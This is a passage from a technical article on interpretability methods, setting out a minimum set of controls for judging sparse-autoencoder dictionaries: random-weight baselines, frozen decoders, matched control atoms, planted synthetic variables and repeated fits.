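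One result suggests that single-atom tests can miss variables that matter mainly in combination with another. An earlier measure of skew, which describes how volatility differs between options, had not passed on its own, but changing it together with moneyness had a larger effect than changing most of 300 random pairs (p = 0.03).

### A minimum set of controls

A claim about one atom needs at least the matched-atom comparison and a repeat run. A claim that a whole dictionary contains the network's variables needs all of the following:

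1. Fit the same kind of dictionary to a network with random weights of the trained scale, using the same text. Report how many different tokens activate each atom alongside the description scores.
2. Train all three frozen versions on the same data and with the same settings. Korznikov and colleagues recommend drawing the frozen decoder's atoms to match the covariance of the activations, and using uniformly random directions for the other two. Report every baseline on every measure, not just the best one.
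3. For each causal claim, repeat the edit with other live atoms at the same tokens and with the same size. Use at least 19 control atoms, the fewest that allow a rank comparison to reach p = 0.05.
4. Plant variables in synthetic data and report recovery separately for common and rare ones. Include the perfect dictionary, to confirm that the score rewards the right answer.
5. Repeat the fits from at least three different starting points and compare their agreement with that of random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity of atoms between runs is still within 1.5% of chance.
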